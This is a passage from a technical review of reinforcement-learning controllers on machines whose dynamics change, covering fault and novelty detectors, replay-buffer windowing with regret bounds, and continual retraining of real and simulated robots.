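| Pusher, altered actions, mass or force | 0.76–0.85 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.50–0.84 |
| Reacher, altered actions, mass or force | 0.65–0.73 | 0.62–0.88 | 0.56–0.99 |

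Two general-purpose change-point detectors scored between 0.66 and 0.78 on Cartpole and close to 0.5 on Reacher. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. DEEDEE did best on correlated noise, where PEDM's single-step errors were often uninformative. But for severe changes to Reacher's actions (last row), PEDM scored 0.95 to 0.99 and DEEDEE 0.65 to 0.72. A worn actuator also changes what a command does, so DEEDEE's overall lead does not make it the better choice for every plant.

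The comparison also has a design weakness. Aljaafari and colleagues label the steps before the change as normal and the steps after it in the same episode as abnormal. If a detector's score tends to rise during a healthy episode, it will seem to detect changes that have no effect.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, measured and removed the apparent skill that detectors gain by telling late steps from early ones. They ran one trained policy on LunarLander, a simulated landing craft with four engine commands, and fitted eight detectors to 30 healthy flights. They then tested nine faults in 20 flights each, with the fault starting at step 166 of 500. They paired each faulty flight with a healthy one from the same random seed and compared the detector's scores at the same step. Under this comparison, the AUROC of one detector, which measures how fast neighbouring trajectories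 diverge, fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so almost all of its apparent skill had come from the timing of the steps.

The next table shows averages over the nine faults. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy scores above a threshold that catches 95 per cent of the abnormal ones. The delay is the number of steps before a detector raises its own alarm, and 334 means that it never did.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Mean delay |
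|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM (prediction error) | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 |
| Estimated density of observations | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 |
| Divergence of trajectories | 0.539 | 0.742 | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.806 | 146 |

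PEDM ranks first on AUROC and last on delay. Its threshold is the highest score it produced on held-out healthy data, whereas most of the other detectors use a high percentile, which healthy scores sometimes exceed. The differences in delay therefore reflect different tolerances for false alarms as well as different signals. CUSUM's poor result also depends on its input, because summing deviations from an average is of little use if the input changes throughout a normal landing.

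Only four of the nine faults alter the plant or its actuators. The others corrupt the recorded observations after the flight, so the policy never reacts to them. These were mostly easy to detect, with a best AUROC above 0.99 for four of the five, but the plant faults were harder. When Mittag and colleagues multiplied every change of state by 2.2, PEDM's AUROC was 0.927, but with a factor of 1.15 it was 0.608. When the factor ramped up over 200 steps, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.869 but raised its alarm 326 steps after the onset on average. The detector that used statistics of recent readings raised its alarm after 81 steps, with an AUROC of 0.799. The hardest fault changed the dynamics only while the main engine fired. PEDM had the best AUROC of the eight detectors on this fault, 0.636, but never raised an alarm.

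All of this comes from one task and one policy. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the comparison to six tasks, ten policies per task and fifteen detectors. PEDM scored 0.917, ensemble disagreement 0.864 and Mahalanobis distance 0.827. A new detector, which compares a model that predicts the next state with one that predicts the previous state, scored 0.958. Removing the backward model did not significantly change the AUROC, and the alarms came sooner. Much of the gain came from averaging the score over 20 steps, which added 0.040 at a middle level of severity. Using the action as an input added only 0.010. However, only one of the four faults in the main ranking, a stuck actuator, changes what the machine does, so the ranking is weaker evidence about worn or rebuilt plants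 than its size suggests.

### Novelty and harm

A high detection score means that something is unfamiliar, but the policy may not be failing. In the DEEDEE experiments, "light" noise reduced the reward by 1 per cent and "strong" noise by 50 per cent. On Cartpole with noisy sensors, DEEDEE detected light noise almost as well as strong noise, scoring 0.90 and 0.84 for the two light forms and 0.93 and 0.87 for the two strong ones.

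Novelty detectors can also make the opposite error, missing a policy's failure because everything looks familiar. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five of them on a real robot whose policy succeeded in 40.3 per cent of attempts. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly passed, on which guessing scores 0.5. The detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.64 on tasks they had seen and between 0.55 and 0.70 on new tasks. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.64 and 0.61 respectively. Not all the failures were due to changes in the robot, but a monitor that predicts failure this poorly would be an unreliable basis for deciding when to stop a robot.

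Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that engineers should judge whether the whole robot is still competent, instead of asking whether an input is unusual for one learned component. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) makes this a requirement on the detector. The designer defines a cost, such as how close a drone comes to an obstacle, and the detector should ignore any change that does not raise this cost. This approach shares the main drawback of monitoring for falling reward, since the robot has to incur some of the cost before the detector can respond.

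*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tries to warn early while raising fewer irrelevant alarms. The paper reports that recent policies often cope with brief or mild unfamiliarity, so its monitor adds up novelty over a window of consecutive observations and combines it with the policy's uncertainty about its next action. An alarm about a harmless change is a poor reason to shut a machine down, but it can be a good reason to retrain, as with the motor that had become stronger.

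### A detector for the accelerator beam

Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, built a novelty detector for the Los Alamos accelerator simulation to decide when a trained policy should be replaced by an adaptive controller. The detector receives the same beam profile as the policy and no information about the magnets' positions.

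The researchers generated 700,000 profiles by randomly perturbing expert-tuned magnet settings and solving the beam equations. They used 680,000 to train a variational autoencoder, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The autoencoder compresses each profile to a point in a small "latent" space, and a penalty during training pushes the distribution of these points towards a standard Gaussian. With two latent dimensions, reconstructions were poor and the distribution was far from Gaussian, so the researchers chose three. A new profile's score is the Mahalanobis distance of its latent point from the centre of the assumed Gaussian. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the adaptive controller takes over.

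Saxena and Scheinker compared 8,192 normal profiles with 128 from a line in which one magnet gradually moved by a metre. As the magnet moved, the beam developed large excursions, the autoencoder's reconstructions got worse, and the latent points left the normal cloud along a clear path. They give scores of roughly 2 to 4 for the central part of the normal cloud and about 5 to 6 for the most displaced magnet. They conclude that a threshold can separate the two, but don't report a value for τ or a false-alarm rate.

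Whether such a threshold exists depends on whether the scores are squared distances. The formulas for the score and the switch both use the squared distance, but the description of the plot says only "Mahalanobis distance". The assumed three-dimensional Gaussian determines what fraction of normal profiles should exceed any given value. The last row of the table shows what happens if the cloud is wider than assumed.

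| What the plotted score is | Normal profiles above 5 | Above 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, standard Gaussian | 17% | 11% |
| Plain distance, standard Gaussian | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 13 million |
| Plain distance, cloud twice as wide | 10% | 3% |

If the scores are squared distances, a threshold τ of 5 would remove the policy from control for about one in six normal profiles, or roughly 1,400 of the 8,192. Reducing false alarms to 1 per cent would require a τ of 11.3, about twice the highest scores from the moving magnet, so the detector would miss that fault completely. If the scores are plain distances, a threshold of 5 looks almost perfect.

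The published numbers do not establish whether the scores are squared or plain distances. Under a standard Gaussian, squared distances average 3, which fits the reported normal range of 2 to 4, whereas about three quarters of plain distances would fall below that range. But the training penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so the cloud may not have this width. If it were twice as wide, plain distances would average 3.2, which fits the range equally well, and false alarms would again be common. The reliable way to choose τ is to count how many of the 8,192 measured scores exceed each candidate value.

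Even with squared scores, the detector could be useful if it accumulated evidence across profiles. Squared distances from a standard Gaussian in three dimensions have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.4, so a lasting score of 5.5 is about one standard deviation above the mean. A CUSUM test with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would reach its threshold after about ten such profiles. Its false-alarm rate would need separate calibration, because successive profiles on a working accelerator resemble one another and squared distances have a long upper tail.

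Saxena and Scheinker did not test the switching, and leave evaluation of the complete closed-loop controller to future work. Their 128 abnormal profiles show how the score responds to a moving magnet, but not what happens after an alarm changes the controller. If the adaptive controller restored a normal-looking beam, the score could fall below τ while the magnet was still out of place, and the rule would immediately return control to the policy.

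## Retraining on recent data

The most direct remedy for a changed plant is to resume training on it, but this requires deciding how much old experience to keep. A buffer of one million steps, the size used in the accelerator experiment, holds more than five hours of data from a machine that takes 50 control steps a second. For nearly three hours after a fault, most of a typical training batch would be stale data, recorded under the old dynamics.

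### What stale data do to a model

Suppose the actuator strength b in the earlier plant, x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + b·u(t), falls from 1 to 0.5. A program estimates b by least squares from 900 steps before the fall and 100 steps after it, with commands of size 1 and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimate will be close to 0.95, the average of b over the whole record. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.1/√1000, or about 0.003, but the estimate is off by about 0.45. Using only the last 100 steps raises the standard error to 0.01 but brings the estimate close to the current value of 0.5.

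Iten and colleagues describe the same problem in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction μ(z) of the next state for any state and command z, together with a standard deviation σ(z). The variance is

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(z).

The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. The vector k(z) holds the similarity of z to each recorded input, K holds the similarities among the recorded inputs, I is the identity matrix, and s is the standard deviation of the noise. The formula does not include the recorded next states, so many old records near z make σ(z) small even if the plant has since changed. Stale data also weaken exploration. The controller gets its extra reward for visiting conditions where σ is large, but after a change σ stays small in familiar conditions, where the model now needs new measurements.

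### The variation budget and the error bound

The analysis by Iten and colleagues allows the dynamics to change between episodes but not within one. It measures the size of each change by a norm, ‖fₙ₊₁ − fₙ‖, which is a single number. The sum of these norms over all N episodes must not exceed the variation budget P. One fault of size 1 therefore uses as much of the budget as 1,000 changes of size 0.001. A plant that alternates between two conditions uses some of the budget at every switch, even when it returns to an earlier condition.

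Suppose the model uses data from the last m episodes, and let D be the sum of the changes from the oldest of those episodes to the present one. With high probability, the error for each component of the state satisfies

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β·σ(z) + ξ·D.

The first term is the ordinary uncertainty, where β sets the width of the confidence interval. The second is the error due to drift. Its coefficient ξ is proportional to √(mγ), where γ is the maximum information about the dynamics that can be gained from m episodes of data. For a linear kernel, γ grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Keeping more episodes usually lowers σ, but it raises both ξ and D. Zhou and Shroff derived this bound in *No-Regret Algorithms for Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2021) for the simpler problem of finding the maximum of a changing function, and Iten and colleagues adapted it to control.

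They then convert the prediction error into an error in the expected return. The part of this error due to drift is at most ξ·D·R·T²/s, where R is the largest reward per step and T is the number of steps in an episode. The factor T² is the quadratic growth already seen in the simulation lemma. The drift part is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which policy ranks highest. The planner can therefore choose the policy with the highest sum of predicted return and weighted uncertainty, as it would on an unchanging plant, and only the data need to change.

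Iten and colleagues propose two ways to limit the data. The first empties the buffer every H episodes, so the model has almost no data at the start of each period, and by the end its oldest data are nearly H episodes old. The second keeps only the last w episodes in a sliding window, so the amount of data stays constant once the window has filled.

### The regret bound

Let p stand for H or w. For both methods, the dynamic regret over N episodes is at most of the order

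N·√(γ³/p) + γ·p^(3/2)·P,

where γ is now the information gain from p episodes, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The first term accounts for reward lost to limited data. Over any p consecutive episodes, the total uncertainty along the controller's path is at most proportional to √(pγ), so the sum over all N/p groups of episodes is at most proportional to N√(γ/p). Converting uncertainty into lost reward adds a factor of γ. The second term accounts for reward lost to drift. Each change affects the buffer for at most p episodes, so the changes contribute at most p·P in total. The coefficient ξ adds a factor of √(pγ), and the weight on uncertainty adds another factor of √γ.

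To see the trade-off, hold γ constant and drop it along with the other constants, which leaves N/√p + p^(3/2)·P. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p² = N/(3P), so the best window is

p = √(N/(3P)).

For N = 1,200 episodes, this is 20 episodes if P = 1 and 10 if P = 4. The table shows the bound for several windows. Because the bound omits constants, its values are meaningful only relative to one another.

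| Window p | Data term | Drift term, P = 1 | Total, P = 1 | Drift term, P = 4 | Total, P = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 537 | 11 | 548 | 45 | 581 |
| 10 | 379 | 32 | 411 | 126 | 506 |
| 20 | 268 | 89 | 358 | 358 | 626 |
| 40 | 190 | 253 | 443 | 1,012 | 1,202 |
| 1,200 (all data) | 35 | 41,569 | 41,604 | 166,277 | 166,312 |

Making the window too long raises the bound more than making it too short by the same factor. For P = 1, halving the best window length raises the bound by 15 per cent, and doubling it, by 24 per cent. Window lengths near the best one give similar bounds, so a rough estimate of P is good enough.

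When P is not known in advance, as is usual, Iten and colleagues, like Zhou and Shroff, suggest a window proportional to √N, apart from a factor that depends on γ. For N = 1,200 this is about 35 episodes, which puts the bound 14 per cent above its minimum for P = 1 and at about twice its minimum for P = 4. The bound grows as P^(1/4)·N^(3/4) with a window chosen for the known P, and as (1 + P)·N^(3/4) with the √N rule. If P stays fixed or grows only as the logarithm of N, the average loss per episode still tends to zero as N increases. These windows minimise an upper bound, and the true regret may have its minimum elsewhere. Even for the simpler optimisation problem, Cai (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Time-Varying Kernelized Bandits*, found a gap between the known upper and lower bounds.

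Steady wear is less favourable. If the plant changes by a fixed amount v every episode, P is about vN. The best window is then √(1/(3v)), which does not depend on N, and the bound becomes roughly 1.75·v^(1/4)·N. The bound on the average loss per episode is therefore about 1.75·v^(1/4), however long the run. Halving this bound requires wear that is 16 times slower. The √N rule does worse because its drift term grows as N^(7/4), so its bound on the average loss rises as the run gets longer. A better algorithm could not make the average loss vanish under such wear, as Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022) note for the optimisation problem in *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*.

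The bound on the average loss does tend to zero when wear levels off. For example, if an actuator's strength decays exponentially towards a floor, the total change is finite however long the machine runs. Iten and colleagues used this kind of drift in their experiments, so they tested the methods where the theory is most favourable.

### Tests on weakening robots

The first test used Gaussian processes, as in the theory, to control a simulated pendulum. From episode 10, the researchers lowered the pendulum's maximum torque to half its original value. A baseline that trained on all past data accumulated regret at a constant rate, while the reset and sliding-window methods adapted.

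The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the amount of data, so the main tests used five neural networks instead and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed. The regret bound does not strictly cover this version. The researchers compared the methods on the pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper with five random seeds and three rates of decay. The table gives the number of episodes it takes to lose half the strength above the floor, calculated from the published decay rates.

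| Task | Slow decay | Medium decay | Fast decay | Window or reset period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 28 | 14 | 7 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 347 | 139 | 99 | 200 |
| Hopper | 347 | 139 | 99 | 200 |

In every setting the baseline's regret rose quickly, and both methods with limited data accumulated much less. The same pattern appeared on other simulated robots, including a quadruped and a humanoid, whose actuators began to weaken only after 200 to 2,000 episodes. Before the weakening began, all the methods performed about equally well.

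These results come from windows that the researchers tuned for each task, ranging from 20 episodes for the pendulum to 1,200 for a two-legged walker. They list one window per task for all three rates of decay, although the bound implies that the best window halves when the plant drifts four times as fast. On a new machine, an operator would have to choose the window before seeing the drift.

The two methods also used soft resets. At set intervals, the program replaced each network weight θ with (1 − α)θ + αθ₀, where θ₀ is a new random value and α was 0.2. This keeps most of what the network has learned while making the network easier to change. The researchers chose 0.2 after comparing several values. Larger values hurt performance, especially when applied to the policy, because random changes to the policy immediately affect the commands. The researchers describe the baseline as having no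 forgetting mechanism, so the lack of soft resets, and not only stale data, may have contributed to its higher regret in simulation.

The experiment with the real radio-controlled car avoids this problem, because both controllers ran without soft resets and differed only in their buffers. They earned similar returns, averaged over six seeds, until the throttle limit began to fall after episode 14. Over three episodes it dropped to 25 per cent of its original value. By episode 30 the controller that reset its buffer could park the car, but the one that kept all its data could not.

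However, the reset period was 15 episodes, so the buffer was emptied almost at the moment the throttle began to fall. The result is good evidence that old data can prevent recovery and that discarding them at the right time helps, but weaker evidence for resets on a fixed schedule, because these would usually come some time after the change.

The main benchmarks covered only gradual decay. Iten and colleagues leave abrupt and cyclic changes to future work, along with ways to choose the window from the data. The dynamics also stayed fixed within each episode, as the theory assumes, so the experiments do not cover changes partway through a task, such as an actuator overheating.

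### Discarding data when a change occurs

A detector can replace the fixed schedule. Brunzema and colleagues treat the function they are optimising as constant until a new measurement y differs from the prediction μ(x) by more than √ρ·σ(x) + w, where w bounds the measurement noise and ρ sets the width of the confidence interval. Their method then deletes all its data and starts again, so it does not need to know the rate of drift. But it checks only where it measures, so it misses changes elsewhere until the search reaches them.

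The MASTER algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the drift, and its regret grows at the best possible rate in several settings, but this guarantee can be useless in practice. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) proved in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that MASTER's tests for change cannot raise an alarm in a run shorter than 1.24 billion steps, which is about nine months at 50 steps a second. In their simulations of choosing between a few options whose rewards changed occasionally, restarts triggered by standard change-detection tests consistently did better than MASTER.

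An alternative to deleting old data is to reduce its influence. *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher, 2016) found that doing this gradually worked better than periodic resets, and that both clearly beat treating all data equally. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to models of robot dynamics. When the method detects a shift, it weakens the influence of past data without deleting it. Its regret provably grows with the logarithm of time and in proportion to the number of shifts.

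Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, tested discarding old data after detecting a change in a deep model-based controller. The controller builds on DreamerV3, in which an encoder compresses each observation into a short code and a dynamics model predicts the next code. The actor and critic train on sequences of codes that the dynamics model generates. During training, DreamerV3 calculates a dynamics loss, which measures how far the predicted code is from the one inferred after the next observation arrives. A sudden change in the plant makes this loss rise.

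The loss also drifts while the controller is still learning, so Yang compares it with its own recent values. Every 100 frames of simulated time, the program takes a reading of the loss, subtracts the mean of 100 earlier readings, excluding the latest few, and divides by their standard deviation. A CUSUM test with k = 0.5 and h = 8 adds up the results. Because the baseline moves with the loss, the test can miss gradual wear. When the loss rises steadily, the baseline mean lags by about 55 readings. A rise slower than about 0.009 noise standard deviations per reading, or nearly one standard deviation every 10,000 frames, therefore keeps the average input below k and causes no systematic alarm.

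After an alarm, the program cuts the buffer from about 150,000 steps to the latest 10,000. Most of these steps were recorded before the drift, but new experience replaces them within roughly 10,000 frames. The program keeps the encoder, actor and critic, and continues training the dynamics model from its existing weights. The reasoning is that a weaker motor changes how the robot moves, but not how an observation maps to a code.

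Yang tested this on a simulated two-legged walker with either doubled gravity or halved actuator strength. One comparison controller kept its full buffer, and another replaced its dynamics model with a new, untrained one. The table shows average returns over three seeds. In these runs the program responded at the known time of the change rather than waiting for the detector.

| Change | Frames after the change | Full buffer | New dynamics model | Shortened buffer |
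|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Actuators at half strength | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Actuators at half strength | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

With the full buffer, the walker did not recover in the time available. Replacing the dynamics model eventually worked almost as well as shortening the buffer, but the robot performed poorly while the new model learned. The shortened buffer's main advantage was therefore faster recovery, which appeared in all three seeds for both changes. No controller came close to the return of about 900 from before the change. Yang did not train a controller from scratch on the altered walkers, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss is regret.

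Yang tested detector control of the buffer on only one change, doubled gravity. In each of three runs, the detector raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarm beforehand. From frame 30,000 onwards, the average return was 203 points higher than with the full buffer.

The method hurt performance when gravity rose by only 50%. The controller with the full buffer recovered by itself to about 900, while the one with the shortened buffer levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was evidently still useful. The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one task and three seeds that started from the same trained controller, and none of the tests involved gradual drift.

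### How large a change must be

In a follow-up, *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) looked for the point at which discarding data starts to help. They ran the walker with five seeds. One controller kept the full buffer, another kept only the latest 10,000 steps (about 20 episodes), and a third used a buffer designed to preserve a varied mix of past experience. The table shows average returns over the 90,000 frames after the change, or over the same period in runs without a change.

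| Change | Full buffer | Latest 10,000 steps | Varied mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 936 | 735 | 816 |
| Actuators at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One actuator dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |

Keeping only recent data helped after both lasting faults, but it lowered the score by 201 points when nothing had changed and by 191 points when the original dynamics kept returning. The loss on an unchanged plant seems to conflict with Iten and colleagues' finding that limited data do no harm before drift begins, but most of their windows were 150 episodes or longer, and their window for a two-legged walker was 1,200. Even when the plant is stable, a window has to be long enough to train the networks.

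The researchers varied the loss of actuator strength to find the point at which keeping only recent data starts to help. Doing so lowered the return by 154 points at a 40 per cent loss but raised it by 68 at a 50 per cent loss. At 70 per cent, every controller performed too poorly for the comparison to be very informative.

A simple calculation explains the direction of this effect. Suppose a program estimates one number that has shifted by M, from measurements with noise of standard deviation s. If the full buffer has N entries and a fraction ρ of them is stale, the mean squared error is ρ²M² + s²/N. For a recent window of w entries with a stale fraction r, the error is r²M² + s²/w. The window is better once M exceeds

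s·√((1/w − 1/N)/(ρ² − r²)).

With 100,000 entries, 90 per cent of them stale, and a window of 10,000 fresh ones, the threshold is only about 0.01s. By this calculation, discarding old data would be worthwhile after almost any detectable change. The walker needed a far larger change, probably because networks with millions of weights need much more data than a simple average does. The researchers point out that the formula also omits the policy's updates and their effect on the data. It therefore cannot predict the threshold on a real robot.

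In one control experiment, after the actuators weakened, training from a buffer of 10,000 steps drawn at random from the whole history achieved a return of 128, compared with 220 for the full buffer. This suggests that a small buffer helps only if its data are recent. In another, emptying the buffer once, at the change, and then letting it grow achieved 425, compared with 288 for a buffer that always kept the latest 10,000 steps. After one lasting change, all the data collected since then remain valid, but a sliding window discards some of them.

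The benefit also depends on the robot and the algorithm. On a simulated cheetah with a dead actuator, keeping only recent data added 184 points. For the walker controlled by TD-MPC2, another model-based method, the gain was 8 points with a standard error of 15. That controller still earned about 800 points with its full buffer, so it had little room to improve. When the researchers gradually reduced ground friction, the average gain was 94 points, but the results varied too much to rule out the possibility of no effect.

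A deployed robot would have to estimate the size of the change from its own data. Yang and colleagues estimated each joint's response by fitting a least-squares line through the origin, relating each command to the change in joint velocity that followed. Their program chose the short buffer if the slope had fallen by at least 40 per cent and age separated stale data from fresh with an AUROC of at least 0.87. In all five runs, it detected the halving of actuator strength one episode later, but it chose the better buffer in only three. It chose correctly in 19 of 24 recorded histories. All the histories came from the walker for which the researchers had set the thresholds, and the program analysed each one only after it was complete.

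A record's age is a crude guide to whether it is stale if only part of the plant's behaviour has changed. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, delete old records only from states near the newly observed ones. They measure nearness with a separate network, which places two states close together if one action leads from one to the other. Once enough records have accumulated around a new state, they remove the oldest of them. The method suits a joint that sticks at one angle better than a motor that is weak everywhere, because a weak motor makes the records from distant states stale too. The researchers tested it on local changes in reward, not in dynamics, so its value for worn machinery remains to be shown.

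### Retraining a robot in service

Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, automated the whole process, including on a real car. Their program compares DreamerV3's predictions of observations and rewards with what happens over the next 15 steps. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, training resumes on data collected after the change and stops once the rewards, prediction errors and training losses have settled.

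In simulation, three actuators in one hind leg of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, were limited to a third of their former speed. Over nine runs, the robot regained a stable walk after an average of about 5,000 steps, or four minutes. The results also include a run in which training never settled and the program eventually ended it.

The one-tenth-scale car first had to adapt from a simulated track to a real one. It initially drove jerkily and crashed, steadied after about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes, and took some 40,000 steps to reach the reward it had earned in simulation. The researchers then put socks on its rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by around 20 per cent as the car occasionally spun in corners. Within about 10,000 steps, the car had settled on driving a little more slowly and earned a slightly lower reward than before. The observation error averaged over all the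 sensors barely rose, but the error for the car's rate of turning clearly did.

These results show that retraining after a change can work on a real machine. The researchers did not run a controller that kept its old data, so the experiments do not measure how much discarding those data helped. While learning in service, the car had to make each mistake several times before its policy improved. Domberg and Schildbach consider such unpredictable behaviour unacceptable in most real applications without further safeguards.

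Retraining also needs a reward, which a robot may be unable to measure outside the laboratory. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) tried to retrain without measuring it. They trained DreamerV3 in varied simulations, then froze its encoder and reward predictor. After a failure, the program updated only the dynamics model from new experience and retrained the policy on predicted rewards. The failures were a locked wheel on a rover, three dead thrusters out of twelve on a spacecraft, and a screwdriver bent by 15 degrees on a robot arm.

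Each robot had 60 simulated minutes to adapt, with three seeds per task. The original policies failed on all three tasks. Controllers that received predicted rewards recovered quickly at first, but their performance then became erratic and declined, especially for the spacecraft and the arm. Controllers that received the true rewards did better throughout and performed nearly as well as controllers trained from scratch on the damaged robots. Orsula and colleagues attribute the decline to the updates, which probably shifted the model's internal codes away from those the reward predictor was trained on.

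## Forgetting and loss of plasticity under repeated retraining

A machine that stays in service for years may need retraining many times, which can lead to two problems that rarely show up after a single round. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses earlier skills as it trains on new data. This matters only if old conditions return, as when a delivery robot meets ice every winter. The other is loss of plasticity, a decline in the network's ability to learn anything new. It matters even if old conditions never return, because each round of retraining tends to end with a worse policy than the round before.

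When an old condition recurs, measuring the return before and after retraining distinguishes forgetting from loss of plasticity. Suppose the delivery robot ended last winter with a return of 900 on ice. If its return is only 300 on the first ice of this winter, it has forgotten. If the usual amount of retraining brings it back to 900, its plasticity is intact. If retraining stalls at 500 while a new network reaches 900 with the same amount of training, the old network has lost plasticity too. The comparison is necessary because wear on the robot could also have lowered the best achievable return.

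Discarding old data because it is stale can worsen forgetting. A sliding window deletes the experience that would preserve old skills, which is why keeping only recent data lowered the return of Yang and colleagues' simulated walker when its original dynamics kept recurring.

### How new training overwrites old skills

Retraining overwrites old skills because the same weights produce the commands for every condition. A policy with two weights can illustrate this. The plant is x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + b·u(t), and its actuator works at either full strength (b = 1) or half strength (b = 0.5). The policy is u = −(w₀ + w₁z)·x, where the signal z is 1 at full strength and 0 at half strength. The ideal gain w₀ + w₁z is 1.1 at full strength and 2.2 at half strength, so w₀ = 2.2 and w₁ = −1.1 would suit both.

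Training on one condition after the other does not find these weights. If both weights start at zero and training begins at full strength, gradient descent raises each to 0.55. At half strength z is 0, so w₁ has no effect on the command, and training raises w₀ alone to 2.2. The bracket at full strength is now 2.75. If technicians then repair the actuator, the closed-loop factor is 1.1 − 2.75 = −1.65, and the plant is unstable under a policy that once controlled it perfectly. The policy forgot how to control the plant at full strength even though z indicated the condition. If the two conditions had alternated quickly during training, gradient descent would have reached the weights that suit both.

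### Why a converged policy must explore again

Learning a new condition also requires exploration. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy method, samples each command from probabilities that the network computes. Early in training, a bonus rewards randomness. The designer later reduces this bonus to zero so that the policy settles on its best commands, and the policy then rarely issues any others. If the plant changes so that a very different command would work better, the data contain almost no examples of that command, and further training only fine-tunes the old behaviour.

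Hamadanian and colleagues found that permanently keeping a little random exploration produces poor policies and is hard to tune. The alternative is to restart exploration whenever a new condition appears and accept worse performance on the live system while the controller explores.

Their main experiment measured this drawback and the effect of forgetting on the simulated web service that resends slow requests. A proxy program passes requests to ten servers. If no reply arrives within a time limit, it "hedges" the request by sending a second copy, then uses whichever reply comes first. The requests follow recorded production traffic, and one job in ten takes ten times as long as it should. Every half-second the policy picks one of six time limits between 3 and 300 milliseconds, or switches hedging off. A short limit speeds up more slow requests but adds load, so the best choice depends on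 how many requests arrive and how large they are. The reward is minus the 95th-percentile delay, which only 5 per cent of requests exceed.

Learning one traffic pattern took about 728,000 decisions, or roughly four days of operation. Without safeguards, delays could grow uncontrollably during that time, because too much hedging makes the queues grow until every request waits longer than 300 milliseconds. The proxy then copies every request no matter which limit the policy picks, and only switching hedging off can drain the queues. While the policy is learning this, the queues keep growing into states that are new to it. In some runs, the queues exceeded tens of thousands of requests and the policy never learned.

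A simple safeguard prevented this by switching hedging off when any queue exceeded 50 requests and returning control to the policy once every queue had fallen below 3. Without the safeguard, delays could be ten times as long as the worst delays with it.

With the safeguard in place, the researchers rotated through three traffic patterns, each lasting more than twice the learning time. An agent that explored only at the start failed on later patterns, while one that explored once for each new pattern learned a good policy for all three.

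### One network or one expert per regime

The most direct protection against forgetting is to train a separate policy, or expert, for each regime. In the proxy experiment, a classifier uses the arrival rate and size of the requests to select which expert acts and learns. Hamadanian and colleagues compared these experts with a single network, testing both approaches with and without the traffic measurements as extra inputs.

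When each pattern lasted about four days, as long as learning took, the experts did much better than the single network. Adding traffic measurements did not help the single network, just as the signal z did not help in the two-weight example. When the pattern changed about every six minutes, a single network with the measurements matched the experts, because its training data always contained a mixture of patterns. Fast switching also made the classifier choose the wrong expert more often, because its information was out of date. Experts that also received the measurements did well at both speeds despite these errors. A classifier error rate of 10 per cent did not reduce performance.

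Off-policy learning can also preserve old skills, because a single network can keep training on data from old conditions stored in its replay buffer. The researchers tested this with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. They tried four kinds of buffer on three schedules. The first rotated steadily through three patterns. The second introduced a new pattern only after long training on two others. The third removed a pattern for a long time and then brought it back.

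| Buffer | Source of each training batch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large | All past experience | Slow to learn a pattern that first appears late |
| Small | Recent experience only | Forgets any pattern that has been absent |
| Long-term and short-term | Half from a large buffer, half from a small one | Forgets a rare pattern after a long absence |
| One buffer per pattern | Equal shares from every pattern | Worse than the long-term and short-term buffer when a new pattern appears late |

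No buffer was best on all three schedules. The large buffer did poorly on new patterns because old data filled most of each training batch. A separate buffer for each pattern avoids this but requires a classifier, which removes one advantage of using a single network. Experts trained on-policy were more reliable across schedules.

A shared network also needs its rewards rescaled. Delays might be about 10 milliseconds under a quiet pattern and 500 under a busy one. Because the training loss squares the errors, a 10 per cent error then counts 2,500 times as much under the busy pattern. Without rescaling, DQN's gains on the busy pattern came with worse performance on the quiet ones.

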